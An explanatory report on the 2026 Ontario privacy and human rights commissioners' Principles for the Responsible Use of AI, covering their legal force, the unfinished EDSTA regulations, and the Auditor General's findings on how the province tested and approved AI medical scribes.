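# Ontario's 2026 Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence

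## The two watchdogs and the document they issued

The *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (the Principles) are six standards for organizations that build, buy or use AI in Ontario, Canada's most populous province. Two public watchdogs published them jointly on 21 January 2026: the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), who oversees the province's access and privacy laws, and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC), which works against discrimination. The document begins by defining AI and the stages of a system's life, then explains each standard in a few paragraphs.

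In their news release, *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles for responsible use* (2026), the two bodies said they aimed to help organizations use AI in ways that keep the public's trust. IPC and OHRC write that the Principles "will ground our assessment" of how organizations adopt AI, so an institution can learn what its overseers will look for before any complaint arrives. Patricia Kosseim, the privacy commissioner, made the same point on Radio-Canada a month later. In the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Interview on Principles for the Responsible Use of AI in Ontario* (2026), she said the guidelines "disclose our expectations as regulators". The two bodies also sent the head of the provincial civil service a letter, *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, with a side-by-side comparison of the Principles and the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence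 Directive (the Directive), the government's own AI rules for ministries and provincial agencies.

### Who the two bodies are

The IPC is independent of the government of the day and answers to Ontario's Legislative Assembly, which appoints the commissioner. The office dates from 1987, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Role and Mandate*. It mainly oversees two freedom-of-information and privacy acts, one for provincial bodies (including universities and hospitals) and one for municipal bodies (including police and school boards). It also oversees a health privacy act that binds public and private care providers, and the part of the child welfare law that deals with personal information.

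Much of the IPC's daily work is handling appeals and complaints. Someone who is refused a record by a ministry can appeal to the IPC, and someone who thinks a hospital mishandled a file can complain to it. Ontarians made 84,400 freedom-of-information requests in 2025, and the IPC opened nearly 2,300 appeal files, 32 percent more than the year before, according to Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner highlights FIPPA, MFIPPA reforms in 2025 annual report* (2026). That year the IPC also imposed its first monetary penalties under the health privacy act, $5,000 on a doctor who had used patient records for financial gain and $7,500 on the doctor's clinic, according to Law Times' *IPC says it expects steady government progress in implementing recommendations*. The IPC also comments on bills and government programs, so it can weigh in on a new technology before anyone has complained.

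The OHRC is older and has closer ties to the government. Ontario set it up in 1961 as an arm's-length agency, and it is accountable to the Legislature through the Attorney General, the province's justice minister, as CLEO Connect's *Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC)* explains. The cabinet appoints its commissioners and its chief commissioner, Patricia DeGuire. It works under one statute, Ontario's Human Rights Code (the Code), which forbids discrimination on 17 grounds, such as race, age and disability, in five areas of life, including employment, housing and services. The Code binds private companies as well as public bodies.

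The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) works on patterns of discrimination. People with individual complaints apply instead to a separate Human Rights Tribunal, and a legal support centre can help them. The OHRC writes policy, teaches, runs public inquiries, brings systemic cases and intervenes in other people's. In March 2026 it made submissions to the Supreme Court of Canada about Quebec's ban on religious symbols for certain public servants, according to its *Celebrating 65 years of advancing human rights in Ontario* (2026). In 2024, before the Principles appeared, the OHRC and the Law Commission of Ontario launched a human rights impact assessment, a structured review that organizations can use to find and reduce discrimination in an AI system.

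### Why AI falls to both

Many AI systems run on data about people, and one use of that data can break two kinds of law. Surveillance pricing is a recent case. A seller's software uses what it holds on each shopper to set that shopper's price. Privacy law bears on whether the seller had any right to use the data. Human rights law bears on whether the higher prices fall on people of a particular age or race. The OHRC has warned that the practice could violate the Code, as Dino (2026), in *Ontario Human Rights Commission warns surveillance pricing could violate Human Rights Code*, reported. (An ordinary retailer's handling of data generally falls to the federal privacy commissioner, so the IPC would have little part in that one.)

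Both Ontario bodies have a role in how a public university uses AI. Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for 'responsible' use of artificial intelligence* reports that students at one university objected to AI software that monitored them during online exams, and that their complaint led to an IPC investigation and guidance. That case concerned privacy. If such software treated looking away from the screen as a sign of cheating, it would flag students with certain disabilities more often than others, and the university would also have a problem under the Code, even if it had handled every recording lawfully.

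Protecting privacy does not by itself prevent discrimination. A model trained on data with the names removed may still use a postal code or a gap in employment as a proxy for race or disability.

The law professor Teresa Scassa concludes in *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles* that AI issues do not fit easily within any single regulator's jurisdiction. She expects both bodies to face complaints about AI. The OHRC's would have to be systemic cases and inquiries, since individual complaints go to the tribunal. The IPC has already begun investigating AI, and Scassa lists formal and informal investigations into exam monitoring, AI scribes that record a medical consultation and draft the clinical note, and campus vending machines with face detection.

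### The 2023 statement and the wait for regulations

The IPC and the OHRC had made one earlier joint statement on AI, addressed to the government. In 2021 the province had proposed a Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework, with commitments to disclose when, why and how it uses algorithms. The *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023), issued on 25 May, commended the framework as a foundation but called for "a binding set of robust and granular rules" for the public sector.

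The IPC and OHRC began by arguing that AI tools often rely on huge volumes of personal information, which may have been collected unlawfully. Even after that information is de-identified, the tools can repeat old biases and produce conclusions that the people affected have no good way to understand or challenge. Generative systems also make errors. The IPC and OHRC argued that all these problems get worse when nobody evaluates a system before and after adoption or consults the people it may affect. Neither the European Union's proposed AI Act nor the federal government's Bill C-27 would have covered Ontario's public sector.

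The statement grouped the rules it called for under five headings: safety, privacy, accountability, transparency and human rights. These match all of the 2026 principles except "valid and reliable", though the statement did raise the concern about inaccurate output. The two bodies also promised to work together on guiding principles, and they kept that promise with the 2026 document.

Binding rules came more slowly. A spokesperson for the responsible minister replied that the government was developing a framework for "transparent and accountable use of AI", according to Global News' *Ontario urged to develop 'guardrails' on public sector use of AI* (2023). The watchdogs pressed the point in a meeting at the Premier's office on 29 June 2023, and the IPC later posted Kosseim's remarks as *IPC and OHRC Meeting at the Office of the Premier of Ontario* (2024). In 2024 the Legislature passed the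 Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA), which lets the province regulate public-sector AI, and that December the government issued the Directive. But EDSTA's AI duties depend on regulations, which the government had not yet made. In June 2025 Kosseim again asked for clear rules and independent oversight, according to Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner asks province to fill legislative gaps*.

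The two commissioners issued their guidance in January 2026. Global News reported that they called it "urgent and pressing" because the regulations were still in progress. Kosseim said it was also urgent because institutions were adopting AI quickly and needed a reminder of their "existing obligations". The IPC had already received complaints about AI.

These two reasons differ slightly. A reminder is enough for privacy law and the Code, which apply to AI systems with or without an AI regulation, but it cannot supply binding AI rules where none exist. Kosseim seemed to accept this, telling Global News that "binding parameters" for all public institutions would come with the regulations, "we hope sooner rather than later".

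DeGuire focused more on prevention ("an ounce of prevention is better than a pound of cure"), which makes sense because her organization works mainly through policy and education. She feared that without guardrails, biased systems could harm groups that have long faced discrimination. Her main example was hiring. Ontario law already requires private employers to tell jobseekers when AI is used in the process, but DeGuire wanted broader safeguards because disclosure does not remove a screening tool's bias.

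### What counts as an AI system

The two bodies used EDSTA's definition of an AI system. Under section 1 of the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024), an AI system is a machine-based system with explicit or implicit objectives that "infers from the input it receives in order to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The government can add other kinds of system by regulation.

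That is a very wide net, as three ordinary tools show:

- A spam filter takes in an email, predicts whether it is junk and moves it out of the inbox. The inbox is a virtual environment, so the filter is an AI system. IPC and OHRC give spam filters as an example themselves.
- A benefits-scoring tool takes in an application and produces a score or a recommendation, which can change whether a family gets money.
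- A chatbot takes in a question and generates content. Under EDSTA, use includes use of publicly available systems, so a school board employee who drafts a letter to parents with a free chatbot may well have brought the board within the definition.

The wording comes, nearly unchanged, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries whose definition many governments borrow. In the OECD version, a system infers "how to generate outputs", while in the Ontario version it infers "in order to" generate them. Read strictly, the OECD phrase describes software that works out for itself how to get from input to output, as a trained model does. The Ontario phrase could also cover software that merely applies steps a programmer wrote. EDSTA also omits the OECD's closing sentence, on how AI systems vary in autonomy and in how far they adapt after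 deployment. That sentence only describes AI systems and excludes nothing, so a model that stops learning at launch is still AI under either text.

The IPC and OHRC call the two definitions consistent, and for the three tools above they are. A benefits calculator that adds up fixed points from a published table would be a harder case. It makes decisions, and the two bodies include "automated decision-making systems" in their examples, but whether it "infers" anything is debatable. An institution that uses such a calculator would be safer treating it as covered.

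Because the principles are so broad, they could call for a full human rights review of a spam filter, which would be excessive. But the instruction is to assess each stage of a system's life against the "relevant" principles, which lets institutions do less for a small tool and decide how much less.

### The life cycle, and who is who in it

Suppose a city buys a scoring tool from a software company to help sort applications for a rent subsidy. The tool gives caseworkers a score for each application that estimates how likely the applicant is to qualify. Such a tool would pass through five stages.

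In the first stage (design, data and modelling), the company decides the score's purpose and assumptions, gathers and checks data, and trains a model. If the data are the city's past decisions, one assumption is that those decisions were right. If caseworkers wrongly turned away applicants who struggled with the forms, the model will learn to do the same.

In the next stage, verification and validation, the company tests the model against its objectives, partly by counting false positives and false negatives. A false positive occurs when the tool gives a high score to someone who does not qualify, and a false negative when it gives a low score to a family that does. A false negative is much worse for the family.

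At deployment, the tool starts scoring real applications. In the fourth stage, operation and monitoring, caseworkers rely on the scores while someone checks whether they remain accurate. If the city changes its income limit, patterns from the old cases may no longer be reliable, and the operators may have to return the tool to an earlier stage to redesign or retrain it.

The last stage is decommissioning, which means permanently taking the system out of use, either because it has reached the end of its life or because it keeps producing unexpected outputs that nobody can correct. The city still keeps the system, its data and its past scores for as long as the law requires, so that a family it refused two years earlier can find out why. IPC and OHRC credit a 2019 OECD report for the earlier stages, but the citation appears before they mention decommissioning, so that stage looks like their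 own addition.

An institution's role as developer, provider or user determines what it must assess at each stage, but these roles are loosely defined. The endnotes define a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, which includes training it, or puts one on the market. The software company is clearly a provider. "Developer" has no separate definition and seems to mean the same thing as "provider". A user is a staff member or agent who applies a system's outputs at work without having designed or supplied the system, which fits the caseworker.

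The city's role is harder to classify. It did not build the tool and is not a staff member, yet the IPC and OHRC refer to an institution's own role as a user. The sensible reading is that the city is a user through its caseworkers. It could also become a provider almost without noticing. If its data team retrains the model on local records, the city has taken part in development and must itself answer questions about training data that it could once have sent to the company.

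### The six principles

In brief, the six are:

1. Valid and reliable: the system gives accurate outputs for its purpose, and independent testing shows that it does.
2. Safe: the people in charge guard against harm, including harm to human rights, and turn the system off if it becomes unsafe.
3. Privacy protective: privacy safeguards are part of the design from the start, and the system uses only the personal information it needs.
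4. Human rights affirming: institutions prevent and remedy discrimination, including the kind that comes from using one tool in the same way on very different groups.
5. Transparent: people can learn that a system is in use, how it works and why it produced a given result.
6. Accountable: named people answer for the system, someone can step in while it runs, and an independent body can review it.

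The IPC and OHRC say the six principles are "interconnected and of equal importance". An institution therefore cannot use strong privacy protection to excuse a tool that discriminates, or accuracy to excuse one that nobody can explain. Equal rank also means that no rule decides which principle prevails when two conflict. For example, to find out whether the rent-subsidy tool underrates disabled applicants, the city needs to know which applicants are disabled, which is sensitive information it might otherwise have had no reason to collect.

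## Who is expected to follow the principles, and what legal force they have

No law requires anyone to follow the Principles as such. Their legal force comes from older laws on privacy and discrimination, which apply whether or not an organization uses AI. Those laws cover different organizations and carry different remedies, so a hospital and a software company that ignore the same sentence of the Principles face different legal risks.

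### Public bodies, and private firms at one remove

The IPC and OHRC want responsible adoption of AI "by the Ontario public sector and the broader public sector". The broader public sector means publicly funded bodies outside the ministries, such as hospitals, universities and school boards. They strongly encourage these institutions to adopt the Principles but do not require it. Some passages also address others, such as vendors, who should design their systems so that the institutions using them can understand the outputs.

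When a Radio-Canada host asked which organizations the guidelines covered, Kosseim replied that it was "precisely in the context of the public sector", according to the Ontario Human Rights Commission's transcript. The joint news release on the Ontario Human Rights Commission's website is looser. It offers the Principles to "organizations" in general, but only public sector organizations "must" ensure that their systems meet the six standards. (That "must" is also stronger than anything the Principles themselves say about adoption.)

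Global News described the widest group of intended users, which included the private sector. It also reported the OHRC's weaker claim that the rules would serve as an example to private companies.

Law firms have mostly told clients to pay attention to the Principles. DLA Piper's *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI* calls them non-binding but advises organizations using AI in Ontario to check their governance against them. Torys' *Ontario’s IPC and OHRC issue principles for responsible AI use* (2026) describes them as aimed mainly at the broader public sector and warns that public bodies may pass the expectations on to their suppliers. That seems the most realistic way for the Principles to affect private companies. For example, a hospital that wants independent test results for an AI scribe has to get them from the vendor, so it requires them in the contract.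 Once the vendor signs, it is bound by contract law to supply them.

### Which law reaches whom

| Organization | Privacy law | Privacy overseer | Human rights law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, provincial agency, university, hospital | Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) | IPC | The Code |
| City, police service, school board | Municipal counterpart of FIPPA | IPC | The Code |
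| Hospital or private clinic handling patient records | Health privacy act | IPC | The Code |
| Shop or software company handling customers' data | Federal private-sector act (PIPEDA) | Federal privacy commissioner | The Code |
| Most private employers handling job applicants' data | Usually none | Nobody | The Code |
| Bank or airline | PIPEDA | Federal privacy commissioner | Federal human rights law |

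Government bodies must also respect the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which does not bind private companies.

The table helps explain why accounts of the scope differ. The IPC has almost no authority over private businesses outside health care, so Kosseim had good reason to speak only of the public sector. The OHRC's remit includes the private sector, because the Code also covers landlords, shops and employers.

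The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covers how shops and most other companies use their customers' data. Companies may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and they need meaningful consent, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee* (2026). The federal commissioner can investigate and make recommendations, but a binding order has to come from the Federal Court.

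The federal rules for companies may change. Kervin (2026) reported in July, in *Faster AI, tighter data, and the CIO in the middle*, that Bill C-36 would tighten the rules on companies' data while Ottawa pushes those companies to adopt AI quickly. The bill had not replaced PIPEDA by 23 November 2026, when the federal commissioner still described PIPEDA to a parliamentary committee as the private sector's law. The federal government also plans a powerful new regulator for online safety and privacy, according to Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work*. Even with new federal rules for companies, most of Ontario's public bodies, the Principles' main audience, would remain under provincial law.

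### What the IPC, the OHRC and the Tribunal can each do

The IPC's oldest power is to order the release of records on appeal. For example, it can require a university to release a test report on one of its AI tools, unless an exemption in the act applies.

Until recently, the IPC had weaker powers over privacy under FIPPA. It could order an institution to stop collecting personal information unlawfully and to destroy what it had collected, but for most other violations it could only make recommendations. The Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), or Bill 194, changed this. The IPC may now review an institution's "information practices", meaning how it collects, uses, keeps and protects personal information. It can do this after a complaint about a data breach, or whenever it has other reason to believe the institution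 is breaking FIPPA's privacy rules.

Bill 194 also gave the IPC new powers to issue orders, according to a summary on Mondaq. If the IPC finds that a practice breaks the privacy rules, it can order the institution to stop or change the practice, or to destroy the personal information involved. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) set 1 July 2025 as the start date for most of the FIPPA amendments.

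The IPC still cannot fine an institution under FIPPA. A court can fine a person who deliberately breaks the act, and Bill 194 widened the offences to cover unlawful collection and use of personal information as well as disclosure, according to Fasken's *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024). The IPC can impose penalties itself under the health privacy act, as it did against the doctor and clinic in 2025.

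The municipal act, which covers cities, police services and school boards, gains the same definition of "information practices" on 1 January 2027, according to the text published by the Government of Ontario. This suggests that similar reviews will follow. Until then, if the city misuses applicants' data in its rent-subsidy tool, the IPC can issue only the older, narrower set of orders.

The OHRC cannot rule that anyone has discriminated, and it cannot award a remedy. It can demand documents for its inquiries, and it can bring its own application to the Human Rights Tribunal when it thinks doing so is in the public interest.

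A person whose only complaint is discrimination under the Code generally has to take it to the Tribunal, because the Code does not allow a lawsuit on that ground alone. Courts can apply the Code within a lawsuit about something else, and labour arbitrators apply it in unionized workplaces. The Tribunal can award money, including for injury to dignity. It can also order an organization to do whatever the Tribunal thinks will bring about compliance with the Code, which could include retesting an AI tool or no longer using it.

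### How ignoring the Principles could count against an institution

Suppose a university buys software that uses students' grades, library visits and log-ins to course websites to predict who will drop out. If the university then bars those the software rates most likely to drop out from taking a full course load, this could lead to a privacy case.

1. A student complains that nobody told her library visits would count. An employee could also tip off the IPC, which must keep the name of anyone who reports a breach of FIPPA confidential. Either could give the IPC reason to open a review.
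2. The IPC asks for the privacy impact assessment. Under the Government of Ontario's FIPPA, an institution must write one before it collects personal information, update it before any significant change of purpose, and give the IPC a copy on request.
3. The IPC compares the university's conduct with the act. With a few exceptions, the university needs the student's consent, or must use the information for the purpose for which it obtained it or a "consistent purpose". When the information came directly from the student, that means a use she might reasonably have expected. Few students expect a library to record visits in order to limit their courses.
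4. Some duties in the act are loosely worded, and this is where the Principles can matter most. The university must take "reasonable steps" to avoid using inaccurate personal information. IPC and OHRC treat information that an AI system generates about someone as that person's own, so the IPC could well regard a dropout score as personal information. It could then ask whether a reasonable university would have tested the scores before relying on them. The Principles have told institutions to do that since January 2026.
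5. Any order has to rest on a breach of FIPPA. The IPC could order the university to stop feeding library records into the software. If the only failing is that nobody can explain the scores, the university has fallen short of the Principles but perhaps not of any section of the act, and the IPC may be able to do no more than recommend.

The IPC has already handled a somewhat similar case, about exam monitoring at McMaster University. Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology, has said the office expects public bodies to have clear contracts on whether a vendor may train on personal information and to complete impact assessments before launch, among other things. Urosevic (2026), in *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns*, reported that the IPC had "already enforced" these positions in its McMaster decision. "Enforced" overstates the outcome,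 since the case ended in 2024 with recommendations, before the new order powers existed. Still, the case shows that the IPC will hold an institution to expectations more detailed than the act's wording.

FIPPA gives some IPC guidance explicit legal weight. When an institution decides whether a data breach poses a real risk of significant harm, the commissioner's guidance on that question is one of the factors listed in the act. The act has no similar provision for AI, so the Principles can have legal effect only through the interpretation of general words such as "reasonable".

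A human rights case over the same software would proceed differently. Suppose a student with a chronic illness stops logging in during hospital stays, gets a bad score and can no longer take a full course load. If she applies to the Tribunal, she has to show that she has a disability, that she suffered a disadvantage and that the disability was a factor in it, but not that anyone meant to discriminate. The university can defend itself by showing that its rule was reasonable and adopted in good faith, and that accommodating her would have caused undue hardship.

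The Principles would probably come up during that defence, since in them the OHRC and the IPC advise institutions to avoid "the uniform use of AI systems with diverse groups". The student could fairly ask why the university applied one cut-off to everybody after that warning. The Tribunal would decide how much weight to give the warning. Under the Code, it must consider a formally approved OHRC policy if a party asks it to, but the two bodies do not present the Principles as such a policy.

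### EDSTA: powers in force, rules still missing

EDSTA is the obvious place for binding AI rules for the public sector. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) sorts its AI powers into five areas in which the government can make regulations:

- **Transparency:** public bodies would tell the public about the AI systems they use.
- **Accountability framework:** they would set out who is responsible for a system and keep records of how it performs.
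- **Compliance:** they would use a system only as the regulations allow, for example only for specified purposes.
- **Risk management:** they would take set steps to manage a system's risks.
- **Prohibition:** they would not use AI in ways that the regulations ban.

The government could also require a named individual to oversee a system's use in certain circumstances, and the minister could set technical standards.

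All of these provisions have been in force since 29 January 2025, but under the Government of Ontario's text, each duty applies only to the public bodies that a regulation names. So far no regulation has named any, so the AI sections bind no one. Parsons called the act "no more than an empty shell" in April 2026. Scassa points out that a regulation could include or exclude universities and hospitals.

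As of December 2026, the government appears to have made no AI regulation under EDSTA. It has made two regulations under the Act, on cyber security and students' data, both filed on 23 March 2026 and in force since 1 July. Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) states that "no regulation has been issued" on AI. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page lists the same two regulations and, for AI, refers readers to the Directive, which covers only ministries and provincial agencies. An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, updated in September, still described EDSTA's AI part as powers to make regulations.

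The cyber security regulation imposes the kind of duties that are missing for AI. Hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies must name a contact person, assess their cyber security every two years and report a critical incident to the ministry within 72 hours of confirming it. If a hospital's AI triage tool starts ranking patients wrongly, the hospital doesn't have to report it under EDSTA unless the cause is a cyber security incident. The other regulation can cover some uses of AI, although it isn't aimed at them. A school board must notify parents, or older students themselves, when it shares a student's personal data with an outside app, and some of those apps will be AI tutors.

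AI regulations would close much, but not all, of this gap. EDSTA sets no fines and gives the IPC no role in its AI part. A breach does not affect the validity of a decision, and the act creates no duty of care that would let someone sue for negligence. If a family lost its rent subsidy because the city broke a future AI regulation, it would need another ground, such as the Code, to have the decision overturned.

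### A narrow rule that does bind

Ontario does have one binding AI rule for private companies. Since 1 January 2026, employers with 25 or more employees have had to disclose in public job postings any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The rule is part of the province's employment standards law, and government officers can enforce it.

An employer can comply with the job posting rule by adding one sentence to an advertisement, and an officer can check compliance by reading it. The employer does not have to test the screening tool, explain a rejection or offer a human review. A company could disclose its AI tool in every posting, reject older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones and still comply with the rule. The Human Rights Code would be the only real obstacle. The Principles are far more demanding, but an employer that ignores them breaks no law by doing so.

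### Whether guidance without penalties changes much

One objection is that guidance without penalties changes little. The Principles call for expensive measures such as independent testing, and a hospital short of money will spend it on duties that carry penalties instead. Even binding instructions are not always followed. The Directive requires representative test data, yet the Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry in charge of AI had not addressed a vendor's use of a small, unrepresentative sample to test a face-recognition service.

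Others are still asking for rules with legal force. Law360 Canada's *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector* reports that a law reform institute wants the province to adopt an AI framework for criminal justice and warns of more police surveillance without one.

Kosseim's answer is that the Principles remind institutions of duties they already have. That is true of some demands and not of others:

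| What the Principles ask | Is it already law? |
|---|---|
| Have legal authority to collect personal information, and tell people the purpose | Yes, for public bodies |
| Assess privacy risks before collecting personal information | Yes, for provincial bodies under FIPPA |
| Keep personal information secure, and let people see it and ask for corrections | Yes |
| Avoid neutral-looking tools that put a protected group at a disadvantage | Yes, in both sectors, unless the organization can justify the tool |
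| Carry out a human rights impact assessment | No. The Code forbids discrimination but does not require this review |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | Not in general. Job postings are an exception, and the Directive has transparency rules for ministries |
| Show through independent testing that a system works | No general duty |
| Let people choose a human decision maker in high-risk cases | No general duty |
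| Turn off an unsafe system | Only if using it breaks some other law |
| Protect whistleblowers | Partly. The IPC keeps their names confidential if they report a breach of FIPPA |

So the reply works well for privacy and discrimination but poorly for testing, explanation and human control, which are the demands most specific to AI.

The words "must" and "should" don't reliably show which parts of the principles are legal requirements. The IPC and OHRC write that AI systems "must meet independent testing standards", though no general Ontario law requires this. They also write that institutions "should" avoid using AI systems uniformly with diverse groups, though such use can already violate Ontario's Human Rights Code.

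Privacy regulators themselves seem to accept that existing law has gaps. In October 2026, the federal, provincial and territorial (FPT) commissioners asked governments to "legally require" proper AI governance in health care and to review or adopt laws so that AI systems meet the same six principles, according to *Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026).

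Some of the new expectations are legally weaker than others. FIPPA gives some support to the expectation of testing, because an institution that never checked its tool will struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. It gives no similar support to the option of a human decision maker. If a university refuses a student that option, and its software is otherwise lawful, the IPC can criticize the university but probably cannot order it to change.

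## Valid and reliable: showing that a system works

The first principle is that institutions should prove that a system works. Ontario's purchase of AI scribes for doctors, which the province's auditor examined in 2025, shows how easily a buyer can accept weaker evidence.

### What the terms mean

Suppose a family clinic buys an AI scribe. The scribe is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of that particular use, such as listing every prescribed drug with the right dose. It is reliable if it does so consistently, for a stated period, in the rooms where the doctors work. It is robust if it performs equally well in other conditions, such as a noisy ward. The IPC and OHRC care most about conditions in which results may differ for Ontario's diverse communities. Accuracy applies to individual results, so a note is accurate if a reader can reasonably accept it as true.

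A tool can have some of these qualities and lack others. An AI scribe that leaves the diagnosis out of every note performs consistently but incorrectly. A statistician might call it reliable, but it isn't under the Principles, which define reliability as performing consistently "as required". Another scribe might write accurate notes in a quiet suburban practice and poor ones in a downtown clinic where many patients speak through an interpreter. It would be valid for the suburban practice but not the downtown clinic, and testing it only in the suburbs would not reveal the problem.

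Accuracy also depends on what goes into the system. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a 2026 study of simulated visits, tested two AI scribes on 20 interpreter mistakes. One scribe carried 11 into the note and the other 12. Mistakes in conveying the patient's words got through most often, 8 out of 10 with one product and all 10 with the other. A scribe that writes down what the interpreter said may be working as designed, but the doctor still gets a false record. A clinic that relies on interpreters would have to test the scribe and the interpreting together.

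### What an institution has to show, and when

Under the Principles, a system "should pass validity and reliability assessments prior to being deployed". The institution should then assess it regularly for as long as it runs, to confirm that its results are still accurate and that it works as expected in varied circumstances.

The Principles set no testing standard or maximum error rate, and they don't specify how often "regularly" is. One maximum would not suit every system, since a 1% error rate is a nuisance in a spam filter but dangerous in an AI scribe that records prescriptions. But the Principles could have asked each institution to set its own limit before testing. They only hint at this by requiring a system to fulfil "intended requirements" for a "specified use", since someone presumably has to write those requirements down. Without a limit set in advance, a hospital can wait for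 its test results and then decide that whatever error rate it finds is acceptable.

The phrase "independent testing standards" is also unclear. It could mean that an outsider writes the standard and the vendor runs the test, or that an outsider runs the test. The second reading fits better with the demand for objective evidence, though outside testing costs more.

Health Canada's medical device rules generally do not cover AI scribes, according to a participant in a working group meeting described in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). By contrast, the Auditor General of Ontario notes that England's health service told hospitals and clinicians in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

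### What the Auditor General examined

The auditor, Shelley Spence, published her report on 12 May 2026, but her office did the work between January and November 2025. The Principles came out two months after that work ended, so the report is evidence of how Ontario handled AI before them and cannot show whether they have changed anything. Some of the government's replies describe later improvements. The auditors have not checked these but plan to follow up after two years.

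Most of the report concerns the ministry in charge of the government's AI strategy. The auditors interviewed officials, compared the strategy with those of other governments, and checked whether a selection of AI projects from five fiscal years complied with the Directive. They also looked at staff use of AI websites and at a face-verification service.

For the scribes, they read the request for bids, the vendors' submissions and the evaluators' comments, but did not run the software themselves or visit clinics. Their findings about errors come from the buyer's own earlier tests, and the buyer approved the products despite the errors.

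### How Ontario tested the scribes

The Ministry of Health started the scribe program and paid for part of it. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, ran the competition in consultation with the ministry and two health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health. The competition produced a list of 20 approved vendors from which doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and others could buy. Clinics can still buy scribes from vendors that are not on the list.

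The competition had two stages. In the first, vendors declared whether their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those that said yes went on to the second stage, where Supply Ontario scored them.

The second stage included a test of the notes. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their own software, without the evaluators watching, and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

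All 20 approved products made mistakes, according to the Auditor General of Ontario:

- Nine made things up. Some notes added referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and one kind of invention was the statement that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and six of them did so in both.

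An invented "no masses found" is especially worrying because it looks ordinary. A later doctor could take it to mean that someone had examined the patient and ruled out a lump.

### How a product could pass without accurate notes

Supply Ontario gave these results little weight in its scoring. The table shows the maximum score for each criterion and the average score of the 20 approved vendors.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average score |
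|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Outside security audit | 20 | 7 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
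| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

A vendor needed 371 of 530 points, or 70 percent, to pass, and there was no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy (20 points), bias controls (10) and system security controls (63) but got full marks for the rest would pass with 437 points. If it also scored zero for the threat and privacy assessments and the outside audit, worth 30 points together, it would still pass with 407.

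A company's presence in Ontario was worth almost eight times as many points as accuracy. A company with no local partners, experience or offices could score at most 530 − 159 = 371 points, exactly the pass mark, so it needed a perfect score on everything else. Asking for a change to the contract would have put it below the pass mark, because companies lost points for doing so.

These are extreme cases, and the published averages do not show whether any vendor came close to them. Accuracy also counted for slightly more than its 20 points, because the clinical format score partly reflected whether a vendor monitored and improved its notes. Still, the scoring allowed a scribe to be approved without producing a single accurate note, which is hard to reconcile with a principle that requires proof of validity before deployment.

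The Auditor General of Ontario recommended heavier weights for accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario rejected the heavier weights, arguing that the mandatory first stage and the scored second stage together gave these matters enough weight. That argument is weak because the first stage tested nothing and relied on the vendors' own declarations. Supply Ontario did accept the minimum scores, which matter more because a high enough minimum for accuracy would exclude a scribe that gets drugs wrong, however well it scored on local presence.

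### Missing documents

The buyer also relied on the vendors' word for much of the security and privacy evidence. All 20 approved vendors declared that they had the necessary documents, but 11 submitted none of the outside audit reports or certificates that would show whether their security controls worked. Five did not submit a threat risk assessment, which looks for weaknesses an attacker could use, or a privacy impact assessment.

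The rules let a vendor offer a date for delivering the documents instead of the documents themselves. Even when the documents arrived, the checks were weak. Evaluators checked whether an audit report was on time and noted any exceptions, but they did not ask whether it covered risks specific to AI. Supply Ontario also accepted the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. It asked vendors to describe their bias controls but did not ask for test results, so it had no evidence on how the products handled different accents.

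Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use AI scribes and study health technology, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the main finding is the reliance on vendors' claims, more than the hallucinations that made headlines. They also cite the Investigative Journalism Foundation's reporting that one approved vendor had advertised with testimonials from doctors who did not exist.

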